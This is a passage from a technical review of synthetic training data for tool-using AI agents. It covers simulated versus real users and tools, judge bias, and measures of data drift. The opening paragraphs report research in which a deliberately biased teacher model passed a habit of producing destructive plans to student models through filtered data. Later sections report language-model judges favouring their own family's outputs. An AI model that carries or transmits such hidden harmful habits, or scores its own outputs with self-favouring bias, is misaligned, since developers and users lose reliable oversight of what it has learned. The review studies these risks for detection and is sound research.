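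The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs in the plan-only test gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. When the student was Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, the average rate rose from 16.2% before training to 25.5% after, but one of the three trained students was less destructive than the original model. This is only weak evidence that such traits pass between model families.

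Screening the plans again with a second language model did not make the students less destructive. The model had correctly identified all five destructive plans in a small trial, but it found only one more to remove among 1,200. Dang and colleagues suggest that the first filter may have helped pass on the teacher's habit. It removed so many plans that, in one run, the rest covered only 22 of the 60 prompts. Each remaining plan was harmless, but the selection of prompts might still have reflected the habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter removed little of the larger models' data and their students still acquired the habit.

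The experiment used a deliberately biased teacher and one round of training. It does not show how often ordinary generators have harmful habits of this kind, or whether such habits would fade over repeated rounds of tool-use training as the preference for owls did.

### When the judge is related to the generator

A generator can also give its students a style that some judges prefer. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the judge was the same model that wrote the training data, or a related one. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each model's answers. Each generator then judged the students against one another on two general chat benchmarks.

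Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge, and let $W_{ii}$ be its share when the judge is its own generator. The excess for student $i$ is

$$\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}, \qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

and the preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students. If each student won 60% of comparisons with its own generator as judge and 40% with the other, the score would be 20%. The table shows the scores for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

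| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows involve two rounds of training. A Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The bias barely shrank, which suggests that a style can pass from model to model even when the original generator no longer writes the data.

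The bias score also rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, with no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. The score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the generators' choices between pairs of answers instead of imitating their text. It was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so using the same model as generator and judge doesn't always cause a measurable bias.

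The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the student 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the preference therefore seems to be for style rather than content.

When a program checks tool calls against a reference, a model's preference for its own style has little influence on the result. The risk is greater when a model judges whether a request sounds realistic or a conversation went well. In LoopTool, for example, Qwen3-32B both wrote and judged the data, so any such preference could narrow the data in every round.

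There is evidence that judges favour their own outputs in tool-use tasks. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 showed almost no overall bias toward its own tool calls. However, it overrated the accuracy of its own call sequences by 0.172 on a 0-to-1 scale compared with a program's verdict, and those of other models by at most 0.008. *GAUGE* (2026), which tested agents on simulated users, found that a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, though this did not change the agents' ranking. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges most strongly preferred customer-service agents from their own model family.

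These studies measure a judge's preference for its own family's outputs, not for those of a student trained on its data. To test for preference leakage in tool use, researchers would have to train students on trajectories from different generators and have each generator judge all the students. Tool use has an advantage over chat here because a program could check many of the calls the judges scored and show which judge was wrong.

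## Comparisons of simulated with real users and tools

Auditors can find wrong calls and leaked test questions by reading a dataset, but they can't tell from it whether real customers write like the generated ones or whether real software would have sent the same replies. Researchers have studied these questions by giving the same tasks to people and to models, and by comparing simulated tools with working ones. The evidence on users is considerably stronger than the evidence on tools.

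### The same customers, played by people and by models

Two studies used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. Each task gives the customer instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and a language model normally plays the customer. The agent calls tools that read and change a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

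Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did.

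The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent asked for a name and postcode in the air purifier task, the human user typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the human took eight. Short, incomplete messages like the human's resemble the vague requests that a correctness filter tends to remove.

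As a simulated user, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, sometimes when its instructions were clear. Making such a simulator vaguer is therefore not enough to make it realistic. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the simulator's overall resemblance to people got worse.

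The researchers scored how closely simulated customers resembled real ones on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, apparently because the simulators had trouble following the task instructions, so a simulator that makes tasks harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

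The study also found that in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's program marked as failures, the human customer thought the agent had succeeded. A developer who kept only the passes would discard many conversations that seemed fine to the customer. Some customers were probably wrong, since they couldn't see the database, and the benchmark has known errors. Language models are not an obvious substitute for the program. GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human. Models may also overrate the realism of generated requests, which some pipelines ask them to score, although this question was about the agent.

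The participants lived in the United States and played a role rather than pursuing their own needs. The researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 rated the person's role-playing as good enough. In a trial of this screening, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted. The screening probably removed some careless or confused customers, so the true gap may be larger.

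### Whom the simulated customer resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simulator represents some people better than others. They ran each shop task five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, and chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. The agent's average success with simulated customers on these 18 tasks is 50% by design.

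About 40 people in each of nine groups then played the customer in four tasks each (one group had only 22). For each group the researchers calculated

$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

where $h_i$ is the success rate with people at difficulty level $i$, $s_i$ is the rate with simulated customers, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

| Group | Age | Success with people | Error, in points |
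|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
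| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The average success rate was close to the simulated 50% for speakers of Standard American English and almost 17 points lower for the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. However, they recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. The differences between countries were not significant.

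Even where the averages agree, results on individual tasks can differ widely. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the gap between 0% and 30.8%. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so it probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, because the agent's success rate over all 115 shop tasks was 67.8%, and new simulated runs of these tasks would therefore be more likely to score above 60% than below it. Neither the 30.8% nor the 39.0% is precise, since each comes from only three tasks.

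The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and the customer alone in 40.0%, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% with real customers. An agent trained on simulated conversations would get plenty of practice at avoiding its own mistakes, but less at helping a customer who has misread something or left out part of the request.

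### Real questions cluster on a few pages

Searching documents is one of the most common uses of tools. Kucia and Gawlik (2026, *Beyond Benchmark Scores*) compared generated search questions with real ones while preparing a chatbot for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students listed questions they had recently needed answered.

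| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the three most requested pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Not answerable from a single fixed page | 0% | 49% |

The page figures for students cover the 165 questions that a fixed page could answer. Most of the others needed personal details or live information, or were too ambiguous. A generator that starts from documents will produce few such questions, so an agent trained on its output would rarely practise saying it can't help.

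Kucia and Gawlik then tested how often search methods placed the right page among their first five results. Their most elaborate method did so for 89.6% of the generated questions but only 52.7% of the students'. A simpler method scored 84.9% and 54.5%. Always returning the five most requested pages scored only 23.3% on the generated questions, but its 54.5% on the students' questions matched the best search method. This fixed list had an unfair advantage, since Kucia and Gawlik apparently chose its pages using the same questions they tested it on.

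The paper concludes that generated questions can lead a developer to choose the wrong method. The two methods differed by only three of the students' 165 questions, so it is uncertain which is better. But the elaborate method's lead on generated questions disappeared on the students' questions, and it took 2.70 seconds per question, compared with 1.57 for the other method.

The generated questions covered three times as many pages as the students' questions but left out a whole category, the academic calendar, which accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions. A developer who measured only topic variety would have preferred the generated questions despite this gap. Generating more would probably not have helped, because a random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set. A developer may have good reasons to overrepresent rare topics, but needs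 real questions to know which topics are rare.

The students' questions may be unusually short because people put less effort into a survey than into a conversation. The generated questions come from one product with its default settings, and prompting it for short questions would presumably have narrowed the difference in length.

### Training agents with more realistic users

These differences affect training only if agents learn the wrong habits from simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people, though on writing tasks without tools. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulated users, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. One simulated user was only prompted to act as a user, while another was first trained on messages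 that real people had sent to chatbots.

In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is not a detectable improvement, although its score in conversations with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the prompted simulator.

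On a test built from real conversations, better prompting closed part of the gap between the prompted and fine-tuned simulators. An assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator had a win rate of 55.4% against the untrained assistant. The win rate was 59.9% when simulated conversations began with a real user's message, 61.3% when the simulator had assigned personalities, and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model as the prompted simulator brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%.

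The choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics and coding. Tool use probably falls between coding and writing, because a tool call can be right or wrong but the agent often has to ask the user for details.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to tool use. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they sent each message. They also trained it in 13 behaviours, such as changing the requirements midway or failing to answer a question. They then trained one agent in interactive tasks with this simulator as the user, and another with GPT-5.5. Across eight environments and nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with, the first agent scored 29.54 on average and the second 26.10. The first did better with all nine users, but the researchers didn't test either agent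 with people.

Phan and colleagues also report a larger gap on tau-bench than Zhou and colleagues did. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the customer and 63.6% when people did. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues' 63.6% also comes from GPT-5.2, part of the larger gap reflects a better agent rather than less realistic simulated customers.

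Training with a simulated user who gives less information doesn't always produce a better agent. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible". They trained agents with 2 and 4 billion parameters on shop and booking tasks, with or without these replacements. On the shop tasks, hiding 40% of the sentences during the test lowered the success rate of the larger agent trained on full replies from 53.9% to 41.2%. An agent trained under the same conditions as the test reached 39.2%, so training with missing sentences hadn't helped. On the booking tasks, the two agents scored 74.6% and 74.8%.

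The researchers changed the training method. Before each step, the agent wrote down what it needed and what was missing, and the training compared steps taken in similar situations. On booking tasks with 40% of sentences hidden, this raised the larger agent's score from 74.8% to 81.5% and the smaller one's from 72.0% to 76.8%. The smaller agent's gain is within the 6.1-point spread the researchers found between repeated runs of one configuration.

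This result doesn't contradict the studies by Suh and Phan and their colleagues, because Bao and colleagues' simulated customers were not more realistic. They cooperated fully, but parts of their messages were lost at random, and they didn't know that the agent had missed anything. Real customers leave things out for reasons, and they often react when the agent asks. An agent can learn from those reactions but not from random gaps.

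### Simulated replies and invented tools

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of simulated and real tool replies. Its simulator is a language model that reads a tool's description and a record of the current state, checks the call, and writes the reply. The paper tests it on 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as ordinary code. From the same starting state, the simulated reply matched the program's in 151 of 161 calls (94%), and for 14 of the tools every reply matched. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether the tool verifies the user's login before or after the arguments.

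ACEBench's tools are themselves simulated, with simple and consistent rules. A live service may also have undocumented limits, stale data and outages. The 94% therefore measures how well a model can follow a specification, and is weak evidence of how closely the model's replies resemble those of live software.

Small error rates also add up over a task. One of the researchers' example tasks, a return and refund, uses eight tools in a row. If each tool's reply had an independent 94% chance of being right, all eight would be right about 60% of the time. But the errors in the test were concentrated in six tools, so some tasks would go wrong often and others hardly ever.

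Castellani and colleagues also discarded 14% of the 85,447 tools they had generated, because the model couldn't simulate them reliably. This filter barely changed the average number of arguments per tool, but it favours tools whose behaviour is easy to predict from their descriptions, and many real tools are harder to predict.

Training on the remaining invented tools raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 43.2% to 53.8% on the live part of BFCL, which uses tools that people contributed. Skills learned from invented tools can evidently transfer to other tools, but this experiment included no comparison with training on real tools.

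In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) compared training on conversations with invented tools to training on conversations with tool descriptions from the RapidAPI marketplace. They used one pipeline to generate about 3,200 conversations of each kind, then trained three models on each set. The table shows scores on BFCL's multi-turn questions and the average of three other tests.

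| Model and test | Before | Real descriptions | Invented tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL | 9.25% | 18.38% | 21.12% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BFCL | 12.50% | 37.38% | 39.75% |
| Phi-4, BFCL | 3.12% | 26.25% | 29.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other tests | 47.64% | 46.30% | 55.93% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, other tests | 49.12% | 57.38% | 56.57% |
| Phi-4, other tests | 24.40% | 56.59% | 57.66% |

Invented tools gave better results than real ones in five of the six rows, but the experiment didn't really test whether realism matters. The version with real tools used only their descriptions. A model wrote the tool replies in both versions, so the agent didn't learn to cope with live software in either.

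The invented tools were also easier to combine correctly. Khandelwal and colleagues designed them so that one tool's output fits another's input, whereas a pipeline must infer the connections between real tools. It might link a tool that opens a support ticket to one that cancels a cinema ticket because both use a field called `ticket_id`. A model trained on that example would learn a sequence no customer wants. The researchers suggest that such false links explain the difference. This fits the audit, where ToolBench, which uses real services, had more errors than ToolAlpaca. Building examples from calls that real tools have already executed would avoid some of these links.

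The test may also have favoured clean tools, since BFCL's multi-turn questions use simulated systems. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference on those questions was 19 of 800 conversations, which could be due to chance, although the difference was in the same direction for all three models. To find out whether realistic tools matter, researchers would need to give both versions equally accurate calls and test the agents on live services with poor documentation.

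### Carrying the gap into later rounds

All these studies compare one generation of simulated users or tools with real ones. None retrained a simulator on its own output, so any claim that the gap grows over repeated rounds is an inference.

Measuring the gap between simulated and real users in a single round doesn't show whether it will grow over repeated rounds. As customers on tau-bench, people were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. If a developer used the same GPT-4o simulator in every round, the share would stay near 49%. If each new model instead learned the customer's part from the previous batch and exaggerated its politeness as much as GPT-4o exaggerated people's, the odds of a polite message would multiply by 5.3 each time. The share would then rise to 84% after one more step and 96% after two.

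Of the multi-round studies described earlier, LoopTool resembles the first case because the model that wrote its requests never changed. Tool-R0 is closer to the second because it retrained its generator every round, though it used rewards for valid and difficult tasks instead of imitation.

A frozen simulator can also become less realistic. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour shifts during training. A simulator that learned from conversations with an older assistant may respond oddly to a new one that asks more questions or gives longer answers. People would also respond differently to the new assistant, so human conversations recorded in the first round would be an outdated standard by the fifth. Researchers would need new conversations between people and each round's assistant.

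## Checks for detecting drift

Collecting new conversations with people in every round would be the best check on realism, but it is slow and expensive. Developers can calculate other measures automatically for each batch of data, but researchers have tested these measures mostly on data they damaged on purpose, and hardly at all on repeated rounds of tool-use training.

### Seven measures and a small example

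Suppose a batch contains $n$ records and draws on a catalogue of $K$ tools. Tool $i$ accounts for a share $q_i$ of the calls in the batch and a share $p_i$ of the calls in a fixed reference set.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of valid calls | accepted calls ÷ all calls |
| Tool coverage | tools with $q_i > 0$ ÷ $K$ |
| Effective number of tools | $e^H$, where $H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$ |
| Distinct call sequences | different ordered lists of tool names ÷ $n$ |
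| Similarity of requests | $\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$ |
| Divergence from the reference | $D(q\parallel p)=\sum_i q_i\ln(q_i/p_i)$ |
| Classifier accuracy | correct guesses ÷ all guesses |

$H$ is the entropy of tool use. The effective number of tools equals $K$ when the model uses every tool equally often and 1 when it uses only one. An embedding $x_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of request $i$, and the formula averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of requests. For the last measure, a developer trains a classifier to tell real records from generated ones and tests it on equal numbers of new real and generated records, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

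In a hypothetical example, an assistant's four tools account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its calls in an early round, and 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% in a later one.

| Measure | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid calls | 100% | 100% |
| Tool coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Effective number of tools | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Divergence from the early round | 0 | 0.21 nats |
| Best possible classifier accuracy, given one tool name | 50% | 65% |

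The divergence, in units called nats because the logarithm is natural, is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}+0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.2}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.1}\approx 0.21$$

A developer who tracked only validity and coverage would not notice that tool use had narrowed. The effective number of tools shows the narrowing, but it can stay the same under other kinds of drift. If the tools' shares had reversed from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the effective number would still be 3.6, although the divergence would be 0.46.

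Divergence has a blind spot too. If the fourth tool vanished and the shares became 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the divergence would rise only to 0.24, because a tool with no calls adds nothing to the sum. Calculated in the other direction, as $D(p\parallel q)$, it would be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both extremes by comparing each distribution with their average, $m$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D(p\parallel m)+D(q\parallel m)}{2\ln 2}}$$

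It runs from 0 to 1. In the example it is 0.28, or 0.32 if the fourth tool vanishes.

### Damaging tool-use data on purpose

The most thorough test of such measures on tool-calling data comes from Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*. They designed their framework for synthetic test sets, but its measures apply equally to training data. It scores validity, fidelity (closeness to a real dataset) and diversity, using four groups of metrics:

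- **Instructions and responses.** These metrics compare the length and topics of conversations, how closely each reply relates to the instruction before it, and how near the generated text lies to real text in an embedding space.
- **Tool calls.** These cover validity, the share of each tool, the number of calls per task, and how often one tool follows another.
- **Final outputs.** These cover validity, variety and closeness to real outputs.
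- **Downstream evaluation.** Several agents attempt the tasks in both datasets, and the framework compares their success rates and their ranking.

The framework measures variety with the Vendi score, which extends the effective number of tools to items that are partly alike. For a batch of $n$ records, the score is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities divided by $n$. It ranges from 1 when all the records are identical to $n$ when they are all completely different.

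The researchers then damaged data in known ways. They masked words in real requests and had a model fill the gaps, replaced part of a dataset with copies of one conversation, and had a model write conversations after seeing between zero and five real examples. In all three cases, Llama-3.1-8B wrote new tool calls and outputs. The table shows results on T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions.

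| Measure | Original | 90% masked | 90% copies | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, requests and responses | 9.8 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 21.8 |
| Entropy of city and attraction type | 4.26 | 2.55 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Distance between tool shares (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Vendi score, tool calls | 2.9 | 15.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Generated outputs close to a real one | 100% | 24% | 88% | 4% |
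| Real outputs close to a generated one | 100% | 69% | 49% | 16% |
| Gap in agents' success rates, in points | 0 | 16 | 17 | 3 |

Copying one conversation sharply reduced the variety of the requests, but most outputs still resembled real ones. Masking raised the requests' Vendi score, a measure of variety, but most outputs stopped resembling real ones. A developer who tracked only that score would have mistaken the damage for an improvement. The entropy of cities and attraction types fell in the masking test, so the two measures of variety moved in opposite directions.

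Only 4% of the outputs in the data written without examples were close to real ones, yet agents succeeded on that data about as often as on the original.

Strangely, the variety of tool calls doubled when nine tenths of the requests were copies. Even when all 225 requests were identical, the Vendi score for calls was 5.6, compared with 2.9 originally. Llama evidently answered the same request in several ways, so some of this variety is probably error.

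The same measure can also work on one dataset and fail on another. The distance between tool shares barely changed on T1, but it reached 0.85 on the multi-turn part of BFCL with 90% copies. On BFCL, however, at least 91% of real requests had a similar generated request at every level of copying below 100%. At 100%, only 0.5% did.

Wang and colleagues tested separately for damage to validity. They replaced some tool calls or outputs with unsuitable ones but left the requests unchanged. The share of examples that a judging model accepted fell almost exactly in proportion to the number replaced. No measure of the requests alone could have detected this damage.

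Simple text statistics were also misleading. As the number of examples shown to the generator rose from zero to five, the generated text shared more vocabulary with the original and its word frequencies moved closer to the original's. But when the five examples were always the same, the generated text matched the original less closely in length, city and attraction type.

In a case study, the researchers made half of the attraction types rare and then tried to repair the dataset. Swapping keywords, such as "art" for "sporting", raised the diversity score from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, partly because the assistant still asked about museums. Generating new conversations with Llama restored validity to 0.98 but reduced fidelity to 0.71. GPT-4o-mini scored well on all three measures. If the researchers had used only one measure, they could have accepted either of the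 worse repairs.

These tests show that the measures respond to large, known damage in a single batch, but not how early they would detect slow drift or how often they would raise a false alarm. The "real" data came from public benchmarks, so a high fidelity score means closeness to a benchmark rather than to actual use.

### How the measures mislead

Most of these measures depend on how many records the developer examines. Even with no drift, a sample of $n$ calls to $K$ tools is expected to diverge from its source by about $(K-1)/(2n)$. For four tools and 1,000 calls this is 0.0015 nats, which is negligible. For 500 tools and the same number of calls it is about 0.25 nats, more than the real drift in the four-tool example. A larger batch will also contain more tools and more distinct sequences than a small one from the same model, so developers should compare equal numbers of records.

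*SIGMA* corrects for batch size in a different measure of narrowing, the log-determinant of a matrix built from the embeddings. This measure falls steeply when the data stops varying in some direction. Without the correction, doubling the number of 1,000-dimensional embeddings in a batch would raise it by about 693, even if their variety stayed the same.

Counts of distinct sequences also depend on how one defines "distinct". *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of 48,000 trajectories, one made with two web tools and the other with 373 tools. The second set had 20 times as many distinct call sequences but only twice as many distinct graphs of how the calls depend on one another. Longer tasks can raise both counts without covering any new kind of request.

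Measures based on neighbours in an embedding space have a longer history of problems. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that the versions then in use were sensitive to outliers and could fail to detect that two distributions were identical. They also proposed replacements. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested 12 measures, including those replacements, on simple artificial data and found that every one failed many of the checks.

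In one of those checks, nine of ten groups become rarer together, which closely resembles narrowing. The standard recall measure, which is similar to SynAE's, failed this check. This may be related to the BFCL result, where recall stayed high despite the copies. All 12 measures also failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can establish whether a dataset is good in absolute terms, although some can help to rank datasets.

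A measure of the whole distribution can also miss a broken relationship between its parts. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* describes a 2025 experiment with four datasets that differed only in how an outcome depended on the other variables. Standard measures gave them almost the same scores. Similarly, shuffling the tool calls among the requests would make nearly every record wrong without changing tool coverage, entropy or the similarity of requests. Detecting this requires a judge or classifier that examines each request together with its call.

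### When the reference or the judge is synthetic

Divergence measures distance from the reference set, so if a model wrote the reference, divergence shows only whether later rounds still resemble that model's output. A reference written by people can also be unrepresentative. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, measured this at Microsoft, using a week of requests to an assistant that creates Excel files. To protect privacy, a language model labelled each request by features such as intent, tone and topic, and only the labels left the production system.

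For each feature, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance $d$ between a dataset and the real traffic, and corrected it for chance:

$$a=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{\bar d}\right)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average distance after random reshuffling of the dataset's shares. In the four-tool example, $d$ is 0.28 and $\bar d$ is 0.47, so the score is 0.41.

Across all features, a test set built by hand over the product's lifetime scored only 0.284. Sets of labels sampled from the production statistics scored about 0.9, but this was almost guaranteed because the score is based on the same statistics that the sampler copied. The 0.9 score also describes the labels before a model turned them into written requests.

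The labelling model limits what this method can detect. When Levit and colleagues had a model write requests from the labels and then label them again, it recovered common emotions but tended to label rarer ones, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as "neutral". If generated requests lost their uncertainty over several rounds, a labeller with this bias might miss the change.

A weak classifier can make generated data look realistic. In the same study, a language model classified 100 real and 100 generated requests with 54% accuracy, which could be chance. Accuracy rose to 65% when the researchers gave it a description of typical signs of generated text, such as polished grammar. If a classifier reaches accuracy $A$ on equal numbers of each kind, the distance between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least $2A-1$. Apart from sampling error, this lower bound is about 0.08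 for the first result and 0.3 for the second. A classifier trained on labelled examples might do better. A classifier can also make realistic data look unrealistic if it scores near 100% by detecting a trivial difference in formatting.

A judge's errors can hide part of a decline. In Wang and colleagues' test on 100 records, the validity judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 with human labels, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If a judge accepted 95% of correct calls and 30% of wrong ones, a drop in the share of correct calls from 90% to 80% would lower its acceptance rate only from 88.5% to 82%.

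A judge that changes between rounds is worse than a fixed one because it can drift along with the data, like the self-filters in Song and colleagues' theory. Perplexity and other scores based on the current model's probabilities have the same problem.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, avoids models altogether by measuring repetition in the text itself:

$$\hat H=\frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}$$

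Here $n$ is the number of words, and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest run of words starting at position $i$ that hasn't appeared earlier in the document. Repetitive text has long runs and a low score. Over six generations of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, the score agreed moderately with entropy calculated from model probabilities, with an average rank correlation of 0.45 within topics. When models repeatedly paraphrased documents, both measures fell over the generations, but they didn't rank individual documents alike. The score is biased upwards for short texts, so Mitchell used the first 1,500 words of each document. It therefore suits long trajectories better than one-line travel requests. It also can't detect repetition across documents, such as a thousand requests that all follow the same template.

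### Do any measures give early warning?

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) tracked the entropy of each model's predictions on a fixed set of examples over repeated rounds. Entropy falls as the model becomes more certain. In five runs on simple stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4, and perplexity exceeded five times its lowest value at a median of generation 6.

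That lead of two generations depends on the thresholds. The table shows another experiment, with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text.

| Generation | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

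In the run without real data, entropy was already falling while perplexity was still improving, which supports Zhang's main point. But entropy didn't drop below half its starting value until generation 4, when perplexity had already risen by 62%. In the run with 10% real data, entropy dropped below half at generation 2 but later recovered, and perplexity never rose far. An alarm set at half the starting entropy would therefore have come too late in the first run and been a false alarm in the second.

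Research on warning signals often neglects false alarms. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* required every detector to raise a false alarm in 3% to 7% of stable cases, so that none could look good just by raising more alarms. No detector met this requirement on financial markets or film recommendations. The detector designed for the study failed because it never raised an alarm. The study did not run this test on language models.

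Different kinds of output from one system can also drift in opposite directions. *Cyclic Adaptive Private Synthesis for Sharing Real-World Data in Education* (2026) tracked how far a system's outputs diverged from real educational data over repeated cycles. Records reconstructed from real ones moved closer to the real data, while newly generated records moved slightly further away.

### A check for every round

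No single measure of drift is reliable enough, but a developer can combine several in a fixed procedure. Before the first round, the developer sets aside a sealed sample of real requests and, where possible, real tool replies. Neither the generator nor the filter should ever have access to this sample, because a model that had memorised it could score perfectly on fidelity and diversity. For this reason, *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) treats authenticity, meaning that a model invents records instead of copying its training data, as a separate quality from those two.

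The developer should split the sealed sample in half and calculate every measure between the halves, to see what values occur without drift. The sample also has to be large enough for the rare cases that matter. In a sample of a thousand requests, a type with a 1% share would appear about ten times. That is enough to notice if the type disappeared from the generated data, but not enough to tell reliably whether its share had halved.

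Every generated record needs a label that gives its origin and round. Because the parts of a trajectory can drift separately, each part should have its own entry, as in this invented label:

```json
{
  "record": "r03-004127",
  "round": 3,
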